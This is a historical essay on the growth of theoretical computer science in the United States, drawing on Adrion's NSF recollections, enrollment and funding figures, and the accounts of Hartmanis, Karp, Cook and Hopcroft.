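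Hartmanis's greatest problem at Cornell was finding faculty. He offered them a very light load of one course a semester plus a seminar. Money from the Sloan Foundation let the department pay more than Cornell's mathematics department did at the same rank, and more than some rival computer science departments. The faculty ate lunch together and discussed department business over coffee instead of in regular meetings. When Hartmanis sensed agreement, he said so and acted on it. By his account, this produced a very strong department, "although we were really overloaded in theory."

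He did not say why, but the conditions suited theorists. A light teaching load helps a person who mainly needs time to think more than one who needs a large machine and a staff of programmers. The chairman was also a theorist, and a new chairman can best judge candidates in his own subject. In *An Interview with W. Richards Adrion* (Aspray, 1990), Adrion, who directed the NSF's theory program from 1976 to 1978, remembered three people at the start, of whom Hartmanis and Patrick Fischer were "clearly theorists". Hopcroft joined soon afterwards. Fischer also founded SIGACT, so Cornell's first hires helped to create the conferences, and all of this happened before the discovery of NP-completeness.

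Adrion named MIT, Berkeley and Illinois as the other main centers. In his account, theory grew out of mathematics at Berkeley and MIT, and out of engineering at Cornell and Illinois. The engineers came from communications and control, and studied automata because they described digital circuits. The mathematicians preferred formal languages and built hierarchies of them. The autumn symposium had the same mixture of circuits and grammars in the 1960s. The division is rough, since Hartmanis, the leading figure on the engineering side, had written his doctoral thesis on lattices, a topic in pure algebra.

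Adrion spoke of camps, with Hartmanis's students working on P versus NP and complexity classes of languages, and Albert Meyer's students at MIT working on circuit complexity and hierarchies of classes. Manuel Blum at Berkeley, he said, "just kept turning out incredibly good students". Graduates of the four centers took theory posts in other departments and trained students of their own, which spread the interests of a few founders to dozens of universities. Allan Borodin, for example, took his doctorate at Cornell in 1969 and spent his career at the University of Toronto.

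Adrion thought that many founders of further departments had earned their doctorates in the early 1960s. Most of those doctorates could not have been in computer science, since Cornell's department did not yet exist and the whole country awarded only six in the subject in 1964–65. (Adrion guessed that Cornell's department opened in 1966, but Hartmanis and the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *We bid farewell to Juris Hartmanis* both give 1965.) The earliest founders must have come from mathematics or electrical engineering, and Cornell's own students spread to other departments in the late 1960s and the 1970s.

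The camps lend some support to the view that departments would have multiplied whatever theory their founders brought. But the founders' own interests had changed. Hartmanis and Stearns had spent years on finite automata and published a book about them in 1966, a year after their complexity paper. When asked which achievement mattered more, Hartmanis answered "Complexity" without hesitating and called the work on automata closer to "parlor-type mathematics". A student who arrived at Cornell in 1967 therefore met a professor who had already changed subject, for reasons unrelated to Cook.

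### Did theory grow because it needed no machines?

If most universities were short of computers, theorists may have filled their departments because they could work without one. A theorist needed paper, a library and some money for travel, while a researcher designing operating systems needed a computer that could crash without disrupting other people's work.

Adrion told Aspray that only MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had the facilities and support to do research that could compete with industrial laboratories such as those of IBM and Xerox. He said new PhDs from MIT would go to one of those three or into industry, but not to Cornell, where they would lack the equipment for their research and a network connection to their friends. According to Adrion, Curtis had been hearing this complaint at the NSF since 1972.

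*Rejuvenating experimental computer science* (1979), by Bell, Galler and colleagues, reported on a workshop that the NSF had sponsored in November 1978. Most people called the paper the Feldman report. According to Denning's summary in *What is Experimental Computer Science?* (1980), it argued that much basic research in computing would cease unless universities revived experimental work on a large scale, and that the decline of this work had already slowed innovation. Three of its six authors worked for Digital Equipment, IBM and Bell Laboratories, which hired the people that such work would train. They knew the problem first-hand and also had an interest in having taxpayers fund the solution.

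In 1980 Adrion returned to the NSF to run a new program that paid for equipment and support staff. In 1981 the program funded several departments, including those at Cornell, Yale and Wisconsin. In Adrion's paraphrase, the Cornell applicants described themselves as a bunch of theorists who would like to try experimental things and needed equipment. The reviewers liked all three departments because they consisted largely of theorists who were turning into experimenters. Adrion said that by 1990 Cornell and Wisconsin had very strong computer systems groups and bore almost no resemblance to the departments they had been in 1981.

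This suggests that the shortage had kept some people in theory who would have preferred to build things. But Adrion was judging a program he had run himself, and he did not say how much of the change came from existing theorists and how much from new hires. Not every case went so well, and he called the result at Yale "funny".

Theory was also strong at some of the best-equipped places, which is hard to explain if it was mainly a refuge for people without machines. MIT had the large computing projects that other universities envied, and it was also one of Adrion's four centers of theory. IBM, which had no shortage of computers, employed Karp in the 1960s and held the 1972 symposium. Bell Laboratories employed Garey and Johnson.

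Experimental work had another problem that equipment alone could not solve. Curtis observed that research on hardware and software systems takes much time and effort and is slow to produce papers that scientific journals will publish. Universities had trouble evaluating it, which affected both research money and promotions. Experimenters also had trouble evaluating it. Denning reported that reviewers of software engineering proposals often disagreed widely about the same proposal. Some rejected a proposal to repeat an experiment because it had "already been done", though repetition is how results become accepted in physics or medicine. Denning also thought that people mistook tinkering for experiment when they assembled a system to see what would happen, with no hypothesis to test.

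Theory was cheap, and universities could assess it easily. A referee could check a proof, and a dean who could not follow it could count the publications. Ease of assessment was an advantage even at MIT. But neither advantage favored complexity theory over other areas of theory. Automata theory also needed no computers and produced good theorems, yet it shrank.

### Vacancies in computing

In July 1980 the heads of computer science departments held their biennial meeting at Snowbird, a ski resort in Utah. There were 83 departments in the United States and Canada that granted doctorates, and 56 sent their heads or a representative, according to the *ACM president's letter* that accompanied the resulting report. The report spoke of a "severe manpower crisis". Eric Roberts, a computer scientist at Stanford, quotes its main figures in *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*:

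- American and Canadian universities produced 248 doctorates in computer science in 1979.
- Fewer than 100 of the new doctors chose academic careers, and they had over 650 posts to choose from.
- The number of computer science faculty with doctorates in the United States rose only from 805 in 1975 to 837 in 1979.
- Undergraduate demand grew by 15 to 20 percent a year over the same period.

About seven posts were thus open for every new PhD who wanted one. The research departments did better than this ratio suggests. In Denning's preliminary figures, 53 departments had an average of 3.6 posts open in 1979–80 and filled 2.5 of them. That comes to more than 130 appointments, more than the entire supply of new PhDs heading for universities, so some of those appointed must have come from other departments, industry or other fields. At the same rate, all 83 departments would have had about 300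 openings. More than half of the 650 posts were therefore probably at colleges that did not train researchers, and those colleges had the worst shortage.

The two theory conferences had over a third more papers in 1979 than in 1975, but the country had only about 4 percent more computer science professors. This is a problem for the institutional explanation, because if faculty posts drove the growth of theory, that growth should have slowed when the number of professors leveled off. Graduate students, industrial researchers and researchers abroad may have written many of the extra papers. The number of theorists on the faculty may also have grown while other specialists left.

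The second possibility has some support. Curtis reported that salary was not the main reason people gave the NSF for leaving academic jobs. They complained of uncertain tenure, heavy teaching, difficulty getting travel money, and poor support for research, especially in software and hardware systems. The last complaint hardly applied to theorists. Adrion likewise remembered worries about losing faculty and being unable to attract experimentalists. A shortage mainly of experimentalists would have raised theory's share of the faculty even if departments hired no new theorists.

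Doctoral education suffered as well. According to the Computing Research Association, significant numbers of students were leaving doctoral programs for industry. Demand for computing thus filled the lecture halls, which justified the faculty posts, while drawing away people who might have held them.

### A surplus in mathematics

Mathematics had the opposite problem. American universities awarded 303 doctorates in mathematics in 1959–60 and 1,236 in 1969–70, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Earned degrees in mathematics conferred by degree-granting institutions*. The number peaked at 1,281 in 1972 and fell to 1,003 by 1976. Bachelor's degrees fell sooner and faster, from 27,565 in 1970 to 16,085 in 1976, a drop of about two-fifths, according to the NSF table *Mathematics degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient*.

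Departments that lose students seldom add professors, so these figures suggest that young mathematicians had a hard time finding university posts after 1970. The evidence is indirect because the figures count graduates, not vacancies. Mathematicians also teach calculus to engineers and economists, which preserved some posts regardless of how many students majored in mathematics.

The slump is interesting because mathematics was so much larger than computer science. In 1972 there were nearly eight new mathematics doctorates for every new one in computer science. If one in twenty of the new mathematicians had moved into theoretical computer science, that would have been 64 people, more than a third as many as all the new computer scientists that year. The growth of theory could have depended heavily on a movement too small to be noticed within mathematics.

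There is little direct evidence of such a movement. Around 1970 only half the faculty in departments with computing programs had a doctorate, and only half of those had one in computer science, so about a quarter of the faculty held doctorates in other fields. Many of these were presumably mathematicians, but the survey behind these figures covered data processing courses as well as research departments. It also recorded only where people were at the time, and they may have moved years earlier, when mathematics jobs were plentiful.

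In Hartmanis's last year at Caltech, in the mid-1950s, a visiting professor from Cornell offered him and a friend posts in mathematics on the spot, and they accepted without having seen the university. Hartmanis could have stayed in mathematics, but he turned to computing because a manager at General Electric recruited him for a summer and he liked the problems.

The best-documented migration into computing came later and involved teaching. In 1984 *The Chronicle of Higher Education* reported that nearly 400 faculty members from mathematics, physics, chemistry and other fields were going to universities that summer to learn to teach computing. Some had heard that their own subjects had no future. Roberts writes that people from other fields soon held most of the computing posts at less prestigious universities and liberal arts colleges, while trained computer scientists remained dominant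 at research universities. Curtis described a 1982 workshop on retraining mathematicians. Its participants thought that at least two summers, with a year of practice in between, would turn a mathematician into an adequate undergraduate teacher, "but not an academic computer scientist".

Curtis also believed that academics hardly ever changed discipline, because their jobs required such long training. He was thinking of computer science as a whole, however, and theory may be an exception, since a mathematician can start proving lower bounds with the mathematics they already know but would have to learn about operating systems before designing one. Looking up the doctorates of people who published at FOCS and STOC in the 1970s, and counting the mathematicians who first appeared there after 1970, could settle the question. Until that is done, it is only plausible that the slump in mathematics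 supplied recruits to theory.

### Cook's move from Berkeley to Toronto

Cook had a doctorate in mathematics. By the usual account, Berkeley's mathematics department hired him in 1966 and refused him tenure in 1970, and he had moved to Toronto by the time he presented his theorem in May 1971. Karp, who had come to Berkeley in 1968, later called it a lasting shame that the mathematicians could not be persuaded to keep him.

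The mathematicians made their decision in 1970, a year before the theorem, so the usual story of a department that missed a great idea doesn't quite fit. They were judging earlier work that included a thesis on how fast one can multiply and papers on pushdown machines. They seem to have undervalued the subject, as many other mathematicians did at the time.

Cook was able to move to Toronto, which already had a computer science department that included Borodin. Toronto gave him a post there as well as in mathematics. Ten years earlier, a mathematician with his interests would have had few such departments to choose from, and Hartmanis and Stearns had needed an industrial laboratory for their work. Losing Cook did Berkeley little lasting damage as a center of theory, since it still had Karp and Blum.

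### Courses and textbooks

In March 1968 the ACM published *Curriculum 68*, a model for university degrees in computer science. It described 22 courses, including one each on switching theory, sequential machines, formal languages and computability. These theory courses resembled the program of the autumn symposium at that time. Neither complexity nor the analysis of algorithms had its own course.

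A recommended course gives a department a reason to hire somebody who can teach it, so *Curriculum 68* could be expected to protect automata theory and do little for complexity. It may have done so in the classroom. Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman published *Formal Languages and Their Relation to Automata* in 1969 and replaced it ten years later with *Introduction to Automata Theory, Languages, and Computation*. The second book still began with finite automata and introduced NP-completeness in a late chapter on intractable problems. Undergraduates went on learning automata theory after it had nearly disappeared from FOCS and STOC.

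NP-completeness reached the textbooks quickly, although no committee had yet told departments to teach it. Alfred Aho, Hopcroft and Ullman's *The Design and Analysis of Computer Algorithms* devoted a chapter to it in 1974, two years after Karp's paper and five years before Garey and Johnson's book. Students could now learn to construct a reduction without reading conference proceedings. The number of students was also growing. American universities awarded 5,033 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1974–75, more than three times as many as five years before.

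## Money from the National Science Foundation and industrial laboratories

Universities paid theorists to teach, and rising enrollments justified the salaries. For American theorists, the National Science Foundation (NSF) usually paid for summer research, student stipends and travel to conferences such as STOC, unless they worked for a company that covered all their expenses.

### From a mathematics program to a computing office

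When Congress created the NSF in 1950, computing was not yet a recognized research area, and the agency had divisions for chemistry, physics and biology but none for computers. Money for research on computation came from the mathematics budget, at first because mathematicians were interested in numerical analysis, the study of methods for approximate calculation. By 1955, ten years before Hartmanis and Stearns published their paper on computational complexity, the mathematics program had made its first grants for recursion theory, which asks what functions a machine can compute at all, according to the National Research Council. These grants, together with one for developing a computer program, took less than a tenth of the mathematics budget.

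Most of the NSF's early spending on computing bought machines for researchers in other fields. It began paying for university computing centers in 1956 because physicists and chemists without defense contracts rarely had access to a computer. By 1970 it had committed $66 million to the centers. In 1962 the mathematics division opened a program for computers and computing science, the NSF's first office devoted to the subject. The NSF then gathered its computing activities into an Office of Computing Activities. Milton Rose, who had headed the mathematics section, ran it and reported directly to the NSF's director.

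This office dates from 1967. The National Research Council gives that date in a chapter on federal agencies but gives 1970 in a chapter on theory. In its annual report for fiscal 1970, the National Science Foundation (1971) dated the office to 1967 and gave a history of the office's awards starting with fiscal 1968, which began in July 1967. The 1970 date probably comes from a reorganization in fiscal 1971, which began in July 1970, when the Foundation divided the office into three sections (National Science Foundation, 1972). The section for fundamental computer science, which included a theory program, had $4.5 million that year. The other two sections, for computers in education and for computer applications in research, had $10.5 million between them.

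Theory may have gotten its own NSF program in 1970, though Adrion, who later directed that program, thought it was older. He had gone through the NSF's records, and he told Aspray that theory was its first real program of computing research and dated from the late 1960s, though he could not remember the year. Either way, the program came before Cook's theorem, which appeared when the office was about four years old.

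Research was a small part of the office's budget at first. In 1967, $11.3 million of the $12.8 million went to universities for computing services, which left $1.5 million for everything else.

### Why the NSF wanted theory

Thomas Keenan of the computing office believed that a subject called a science had to have theory. He said that the subject "had achieved the title 'computer science' without much science in it", in a passage that the National Research Council quotes from a 1996 work by Aspray and others.

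Keenan was looking back over some 25 years, and people tend to remember their motives as neater than they were. The annual report for fiscal 1970 gives the official reasoning of the day, which was more practical. The National Science Foundation wrote that the computing industry stood on "a rather narrow research base", which academic work would broaden while training specialists. It wanted theoretical understanding and experimental evidence to guide the development of computers. The two accounts are compatible, since an agency that answers to Congress would stress usefulness in print even if its staff also cared about the subject's standing.

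The NSF's procedures favored theory. It mostly funded single researchers, whose proposals it sent to other scientists for review, and a theorist's project was small and cheap enough for such a grant. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) instead paid for teams that built large systems. Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office in the late 1960s, could not remember ever funding one individual's work.

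Theorists also wrote better proposals. Adrion thought that people who built systems had learned their habits on big defense projects, where they could say that something would probably work and ask for money to build it, without explaining what a small experiment would prove. When both groups submitted proposals on distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once), reviewers rated the theorists' proposals higher. Like theory's low cost, this advantage helped every kind of theory.

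### How much theory received

The National Research Council gives figures for 1973 and 1996:

| | 1973 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF spending on theory, in dollars of the year | under $2 million | almost $7 million |
| The same, in 1996 dollars | $6.1 million | $6.9 million |
| Theory's share of NSF computing research | 20 percent | 7 percent |
| All NSF computing research, in 1996 dollars | about $30 million | about $99 million |

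The last row is calculated from the two rows above it and is only as precise as the rounded percentages. After inflation, theory's budget rose by 13 percent in 23 years, or about half a percent a year, while the budget for the rest of the NSF's computing research nearly quadrupled.

However, "theory" probably covered much more in 1973 than in 1996. When Adrion arrived in 1976, the program paid for complexity theory and "a little bit of what's left of automata", but also for the meaning of programming languages, automatic theorem proving, part of machine learning, and all numerical and symbolic computing. Over the years the NSF moved these other subjects into different programs. In Adrion's view, the program in 1990 was only a fraction of what he had managed. If the 1973 figure includes the subjects that later moved and the 1996 figure does not, then money for complexity and algorithms grew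 by a good deal more than 13 percent, and part of the fall from 20 percent to 7 comes from reclassifying subjects. The National Research Council does not mention any adjustment for this.

Even allowing generously for relabeling, the field seems to have grown faster than its grants. Adrion said in 1990 that the number of theorists was "way up" and the share of successful proposals "way down". Someone other than the NSF must have paid for most of the growth after 1973, most likely the universities, which paid professors nine months' salary whether or not they held a grant.

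In 1967 theory shared $1.5 million with all the office's other research and its educational work. By 1973 theory alone had nearly $2 million, so its budget probably grew fastest just before and during the rise of complexity theory. This early money may have helped the field to start, but the two figures from 1973 and later show that the number of theorists could keep growing without steady increases in funding.

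### What a grant bought

Adrion said the usual theory grant paid for at most one student, travel to FOCS, and the professor's salary for the summer months, which the university did not cover. It did not pay for a laboratory or staff, and a professor who lost it could continue proving theorems during the academic year.

To estimate how many researchers such grants could support, one needs the average size of a grant. The National Science Foundation reported an average of $43,734 for research grants in all sciences in fiscal 1971. Its mathematics program made 535 grants that year for $12.93 million, or about $24,200 each. A theory grant should have looked more like a grant in mathematics, since neither field needs much equipment. The estimate below makes four assumptions:

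- The program had the full $2 million, although the true figure was somewhat lower.
- Prices had not changed between 1971 and 1973, although they had risen.
- Each grant supported one professor.
- A grant lasted either one year or two.

| Average grant | Grants a year from $2 million | Professors supported if a grant lasts one year | Professors supported if it lasts two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $43,734 (all sciences) | 46 | 46 | 91 |
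| $24,200 (mathematics) | 83 | 83 | 165 |

According to the National Research Council, the NSF had supported nearly 400 projects in the theory of computation by 1980. At 83 grants a year, it would have made over 660 from 1973 to 1980 alone. At 46 a year, it would have made 368, leaving a few dozen for the years before 1973. The larger grant size therefore fits better, unless the count treats a renewed grant as the same project. A reasonable guess is that between 50 and 100 professors held theory grants at any one time in the mid-1970s. The NSF's *Grants and Awards for Fiscal Year 1972* lists grants by researcher, institution and amount, so a reader could replace this guess with a count for that year.

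The field's two main conferences accepted only 59 papers in 1975, some of them from abroad or from companies, so the funding program may have reached most of the American professors who published there regularly.

The program reached far fewer students, with at most one per grant and no more than 50 to 100 at once. A doctorate took about six years, so theory grants could have paid for perhaps 8 to 17 of the roughly 200 computer science doctorates that American universities awarded each year. Other theory students presumably lived on fellowships or by teaching the growing number of undergraduates. The grants paid for established theorists' summers and travel but did much less to train new theorists.

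### Did program directors choose the subjects?

An NSF program director decides, with reviewers' advice, which proposals in a subject get money, so a director who controlled nearly all of a field's funding could shape the field by his or her taste. Adrion thought this had happened in theoretical computer science. He said the NSF had changed its approach to funding the subject several times, and that the changes had great effect because the NSF was "really the only source of funding". By 1990 the only other place a theorist of the FOCS and STOC kind could apply was the National Security Agency, which was interested in little beyond number theory and codes.

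In his telling, though, the changes came late. Kent Curtis managed theory early on, followed, Adrion thought, by Keenan and then Bruce Barnes. Until Adrion himself left in 1978, there was enough money for people who were doing good work, and the subjects they chose did not reflect any deliberate decision by program directors. Then the policy changed three times:

- **George Davida**, a cryptographer at Wisconsin, followed Adrion. He liked theory applied to new areas such as databases, parallel machines and codes, and to pay for it he tightened the money for core theory. He also moved numerical computing out of the program.
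- His successor, probably **Meera Blattner**, wanted to fund as many people as possible with as little money as possible. About 80 percent of applicants succeeded in the year she ran the program, but the grants paid for almost no graduate students. She returned to core theory and dropped much of what Davida had started.
- A later director brought some of the applied subjects back. He also gave a few strong groups, such as those at MIT, Berkeley and Yale, money for postdoctoral researchers and two or three students each.

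The typist of the interview spelled names by ear. "DeVida" is clearly Davida, whose work on codes Adrion describes. "Myra Glattner" seems to be Blattner, who worked on formal languages, as Adrion says his second successor did. The third director appears as "Trinioski", which may be misspelled.

Complexity theory grew before the foundation's program directors tried to steer research. It accounted for nearly half the papers at the two main conferences by 1975, when, by Adrion's account, the directors were following the field. Papers on programs, including databases and communicating processes, rose from 10 in 1975 to 15 in 1979. Davida's grants for such subjects are very unlikely to have caused that increase, since he had been in charge for at most about a year by then.

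Adrion had a stake in this account, since he was describing his own years in the job as neutral and his successors' as years of interference. But his description of the NSF program in 1976, mostly complexity with a remnant of automata theory, matches the conference programs of the time. One would expect this if reviewers decided which proposals to fund, because they were presumably the same people who wrote and selected the conference papers. A program run this way reinforces a change already under way. Automata theorists who applied in 1976 had to convince colleagues who had largely lost interest in automata.

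The steering Adrion described mostly affected work at the borders of the field. When Davida moved numerical computing to another program, theorists who studied how many operations a numerical problem requires had to compete with specialists in numerical methods and "sort of got lost". When Blattner dropped theoretical work on databases and computer architecture, Curtis spent much time pressing other program directors to take it on, but they preferred experiments and gave in slowly.

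Cryptography is the best case that funding affected the content of theory. Until the 1970s, government agencies did most research on codes and kept it secret. Martin Hellman of Stanford eventually persuaded the NSF to support his work, and in 1976 he and Whitfield Diffie published the idea of a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message but not to decrypt it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT made the idea practical with money from the NSF and the Office of Naval Research. In their method, the recipient publishes the product of two huge prime numbers and keeps the primes secret. An eavesdropper would have to find the primes to read the message, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

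The National Security Agency wanted to review cryptography research before publication. The National Research Council judged the NSF's support critical because it allowed researchers to develop and publish their ideas openly. The dispute ended when the agency's head, Bobby Inman, decided to cooperate with academics, and the NSF helped his agency set up an open program of its own. The NSF had not sought out cryptographers, however. Hellman had the idea and had to persuade the foundation to fund it.

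### The Office of Naval Research

The Office of Naval Research was the main exception to theorists' dependence on the NSF. Congress created it in 1946 to continue scientists' wartime work. It supported mathematics, particularly numerical analysis, and paid for conferences and publications on computing. Members of the office helped found the Association for Computing Machinery in 1947, which began running STOC more than twenty years later.

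In 1949 the Office of Naval Research spent nearly 65 percent of its budget for mathematical research on one MIT project, the Whirlwind computer. By the 1970s it was making small grants much as the NSF did. Adrion recalled that it was "as free and open as NSF" when Marvin Denicoff handled computing there. The two agencies often collaborated, and ARPA gave much more money to the best of the small projects they had started. The office helped pay for the 1972 symposium where Karp presented his list of problems and for the MIT group's work on codes. No figure for its total spending on theory is available, so the claim that the NSF was nearly the only source of funding may be somewhat too strong for the 1970s.

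Military money for research became harder to get just as complexity theory was beginning to grow quickly. In 1969 Congress barred the armed forces from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a military function. The law did not last long, but by 1975 the Pentagon's funding of mathematics and computer science had fallen to its lowest level in two decades. Researchers turned to the National Science Foundation instead. In its report for fiscal 1970, the foundation described a sharp rise in requests from mathematics and the physical sciences and attributed it to changed priorities at other agencies.

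Between fiscal 1969 and 1971 the NSF's mathematics budget hardly changed, but the number of grants rose from 462 to 535, so the average grant fell from about $27,500 to $24,200. Over roughly the same years the NSF was setting up a separate program for theoretical computer science. Young logicians interested in computation had a good reason to apply there, though nobody seems to have counted how many did.

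Complexity theory made its largest gains at the conferences between 1971 and 1975, while military support for mathematics and computing was shrinking. This timing is some evidence against the idea that money drove the field. The cuts probably did little damage to theory, because ARPA had never funded much of it and the NSF's theory program made up for some of the loss.

### General Electric, IBM and Bell Laboratories

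Much of the important early work took place at companies that did not depend on NSF money. In 1959 Michael Rabin and Dana Scott, working at IBM, published the paper that made the study of finite automata a mature theory. The logician Hao Wang, who worked at Bell Laboratories and IBM, showed in the early 1960s how the form of a logical problem determines whether a general method can decide it. Hartmanis and Stearns, Garey and Johnson, and the young Karp also worked for companies.

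Managers at industrial laboratories had several reasons to pay for theoretical research. The National Research Council argues that the large laboratories let people produce directly useful results while they pursued longer projects alongside them. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication, apparently worked on it for a decade before he told anyone outside. Managers also supported the writing of books, because a good book brought prestige and attracted recruits. This helps to explain how Michael Garey and David Johnson of Bell Labs found the time to collect and classify 300 problems for *Computers and Intractability* (1979).

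An industrial theorist also had more time for research than a grant could pay for. If summer support meant two months' pay, the NSF funded 100 to 200 months of research a year by the 50 to 100 professors it supported, equivalent to about eight to 17 people working full time. One laboratory with a dozen theorists could match that. These figures exclude professors' research during the academic year, which their universities paid for.

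Some of the money for industrial research came from the federal government. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35 percent as late as 1963, and the Pentagon funded about a quarter of Bell Laboratories' research on transistors in the 1950s. Nobody has shown that these contracts paid for work on automata or complexity, but they made it easier for a company to keep a few mathematicians whose results might never reach a product.

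The National Research Council says that the NSF funded the bulk of theoretical work in the field, which is probably true of work done at universities. In the cases it examined, American academics almost always acknowledged federal support. But General Electric has a better claim than any agency to have supported the beginnings of complexity theory, and Karp learned at IBM about the practical problems that he later proved NP-complete or tried to solve.

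Companies were less suited to turning a few good papers into a field, because they did not grant doctorates and might not replace a theorist who left. Hartmanis could train doctoral students in complexity only after he left General Electric for Cornell, where the NSF supported his research. Companies seem to have contributed more to the discoveries, and the NSF more to spreading them through the universities. There were exceptions, since Cook made his discovery at a university and Garey and Johnson did much to spread it from an industrial laboratory.

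### TheoryNet

Late in Adrion's time as program director, he and Frederick Weingarten, who ran the NSF's program for special projects, funded TheoryNet, an electronic mail service for the whole theory community. Theorists could not easily have bought such a service individually, and most were not at the universities and companies that worked for ARPA and were linked by its computer network, the ARPANET. Instead of building a network, the NSF bought a centralized service from a commercial supplier, whose name Adrion could no longer recall with certainty. The service reached as far as Australia.

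Weingarten then hired a friend to study the results. The friend was apparently Starr Roxanne Hiltz ("van Heltz" in the transcript), a sociologist who studied how people worked together through computers. According to Adrion, the study traced a lot of research collaboration directly to TheoryNet.

That recollection is thin evidence, because Adrion gave no figures and was praising a service he had funded. The person who commissioned the study had also helped to pay for the service and was a friend of the study's author. The theorists who used electronic mail most may have been the ones who would have collaborated most without it. To tell whether the service increased collaboration, one would need to know whether pairs of theorists who had never worked together began to do so after both joined, and whether similar pairs outside the service did not. The finding is still plausible, because theorists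 exchange arguments that fit in a few lines of text, and most departments had only a handful of theorists. A specialist at a small department who saw the others twice a year, at FOCS and STOC, had the most to gain from electronic mail.

TheoryNet also influenced the NSF's next step, a network for all computer scientists. The agency's computer science advisers had asked for one around 1970, but it took about ten years to overcome resistance inside the NSF and at the White House budget office. One senior NSF official thought the ARPANET already met the need. Some of the intended users were also unenthusiastic. Adrion remembered that people at the University of Connecticut considered a network a waste of money because they could telephone or visit a colleague.

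Lawrence Landweber, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had worked on automata theory, wrote the first proposal. It got terrible reviews because of the cost of buying high-speed lines to the ARPANET, but Curtis found money for a workshop that produced a cheaper design. The new design let large departments connect to the ARPANET and small ones exchange mail over telephone lines. The NSF funded it as CSNET for about $2.5 million to $3 million, more than theory's whole budget for 1973. Adrion guessed that the plan finally got through partly because of the TheoryNet study. The other reason was that Curtis had bundled it with the program that bought equipment for departments.

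TheoryNet began shortly before Adrion left the NSF in 1978, about three years after complexity theory had risen at FOCS and STOC, so electronic mail could not have caused that rise. Mail may have helped theorists work together in the 1980s, but they had already chosen their subject by meeting in person and reading one another's papers.

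## What participants and historians say drove the growth

Adrion talked a great deal about funding when he recalled his years at the National Science Foundation (NSF), whereas the theorists talk mostly about ideas, colleagues and luck. Juris Hartmanis, Richard Karp, Stephen Cook and John Hopcroft have described how they came to the subject, and in some cases why others followed.

### Hartmanis and the terrain around a problem

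Hartmanis learned how to do research from a problem he failed to solve. As a doctoral student at Caltech he worked on lattices, which are orderings where any two elements have a nearest common element above them and another below. His adviser wanted him to prove that every lattice sits inside a lattice of partitions (the ways of dividing a set into groups). He says in the interview that Shustek edited that, after a long struggle, he decided to "look at the terrain around the problem". He invented a more general kind of partition that behaved like lines in geometry, and solving the problem for those gave him his thesis.

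Hartmanis and Richard Stearns later did much the same at General Electric. Hideo Yamada had studied machines that must print the digits of a sequence at a steady pace, and had shown that they cannot print some computable sequences. Yamada's paper dealt with a single time limit, but Hartmanis and Stearns thought there should be a theory of all time limits that would classify every computation. They set it out in their 1965 paper.

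Hartmanis calls conditions at the laboratory "almost ideal". He had no teaching, and nobody ordered him to work on particular problems, so he was free to fail. He admired Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication so much that he tried to apply it to computing, but the attempt produced only an exploratory paper on entropy that led to little.

The company gave him this freedom for a commercial reason. Richard Shuey, the manager who recruited him, had persuaded General Electric that it could become a great computer company and would need a science base to do so. The company therefore funded the first major paper in complexity theory in the hope of succeeding in computers, although its computer business failed.

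Hartmanis says less about why other people took up the subject. He and Stearns first submitted their paper to the ACM's own journal, then worried that few people would study so much mathematics and published it elsewhere. He says that as more people worked on complexity, they felt the need for their own conference, and in 1986 they held the first one, "Structure in Complexity Theory". Growth did come before that specialized conference, but STOC began in 1969, before most of the growth of complexity theory.

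In the obituary *Juris Hartmanis (1928-2022)*, his former doctoral student Lane Hemaspaandra describes how Hartmanis drew people in. He says Hartmanis liked a paper to pose an important question, capture it in a simple formalism and prove something that gave insight, and was delighted when others then took up the question. Hemaspaandra adds that without Hartmanis the field would not exist in its current form and strength. He was writing as a grateful student and probably overstates the case, since Jack Edmonds and Alan Cobham were working out what makes a computation efficient at about the same time.

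### An idea "in the air"

In his Turing Award lecture, Karp described two lines of research that developed side by side in the 1960s. Some mathematicians looked for fast methods for combinatorial problems such as matching and routing. Others built on the logicians of the 1930s, who had asked what machines can compute at all. Karp worked on combinatorial problems at IBM and learned much of the logic from Michael Rabin, a founder of automata theory who was visiting IBM from Jerusalem. The two lived in the same apartment building and talked on the long drive to work they shared.

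Karp's collaboration with Edmonds also began by chance. In 1967 Karp found a flaw in the standard method for network flow, the problem of how much of a commodity can pass through links of limited capacity. When he gave a talk on it at Princeton, the audience told him that Edmonds had presented very similar results the week before. Working with Edmonds strengthened Karp's half-formed ideas about computational complexity.

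Karp says people in combinatorial optimization already knew informally that one problem could stand for the rest. In 1960 George Dantzig published a paper on the power of integer programming, which asks whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution in whole numbers. Integer programming can express all the commonly encountered problems in combinatorial optimization. No field grew out of this idea in the eleven years before Cook's paper. Karp thinks Cook's paper made the difference because it turned folklore into something one could prove about a given problem.

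This is the best argument for the discovery explanation in any of the founders' accounts, because it identifies what the discovery added, which was claims that students could prove in a thesis and referees could check. But the comparison with Dantzig's idea doesn't isolate the effect of a theorem, because in 1960 computing also had hardly any departments, theory conferences or doctoral students.

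In *An Interview with Stephen Cook* (Frana, 2002), Cook was modest about his own part. He said he had thought about complexity throughout his years at Berkeley, but the idea of NP-completeness came to him just before he gave the paper. Many people already felt that certain problems were hard, and Rabin was trying to prove it for the traveling salesman problem. Cook said there was "something in the air" and that he had supplied a definition and a result that crystallized it. He credited Karp with spreading the idea, and remembered him touring the United States to talk about these problems and finding new ones. Cook had not realized how many natural problems would turn out to be NP-complete.

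Cook's statement that someone else might have proved the theorem first deserves some trust, because prizewinners have little to gain from saying so. Leonid Levin's independent discovery at about the same time supports it. If others were already close to the idea, the theorem would probably have appeared within a few years even without Cook, and the conditions that had so many people thinking about the same question matter more than his individual contribution.

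### Hopcroft's accident

Hopcroft became a theorist because a university needed someone to teach a course. He earned his doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 1964 and went to Princeton as an engineer. He "stumbled" into teaching theory because computers were becoming important and few universities taught the subject, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *How an Electrical Engineer Molded Computer Science at Cornell and Beyond* (2020). The field's newness then hooked him, according to the summary of a 2010 interview in the National Academy of Sciences' *John Hopcroft*.

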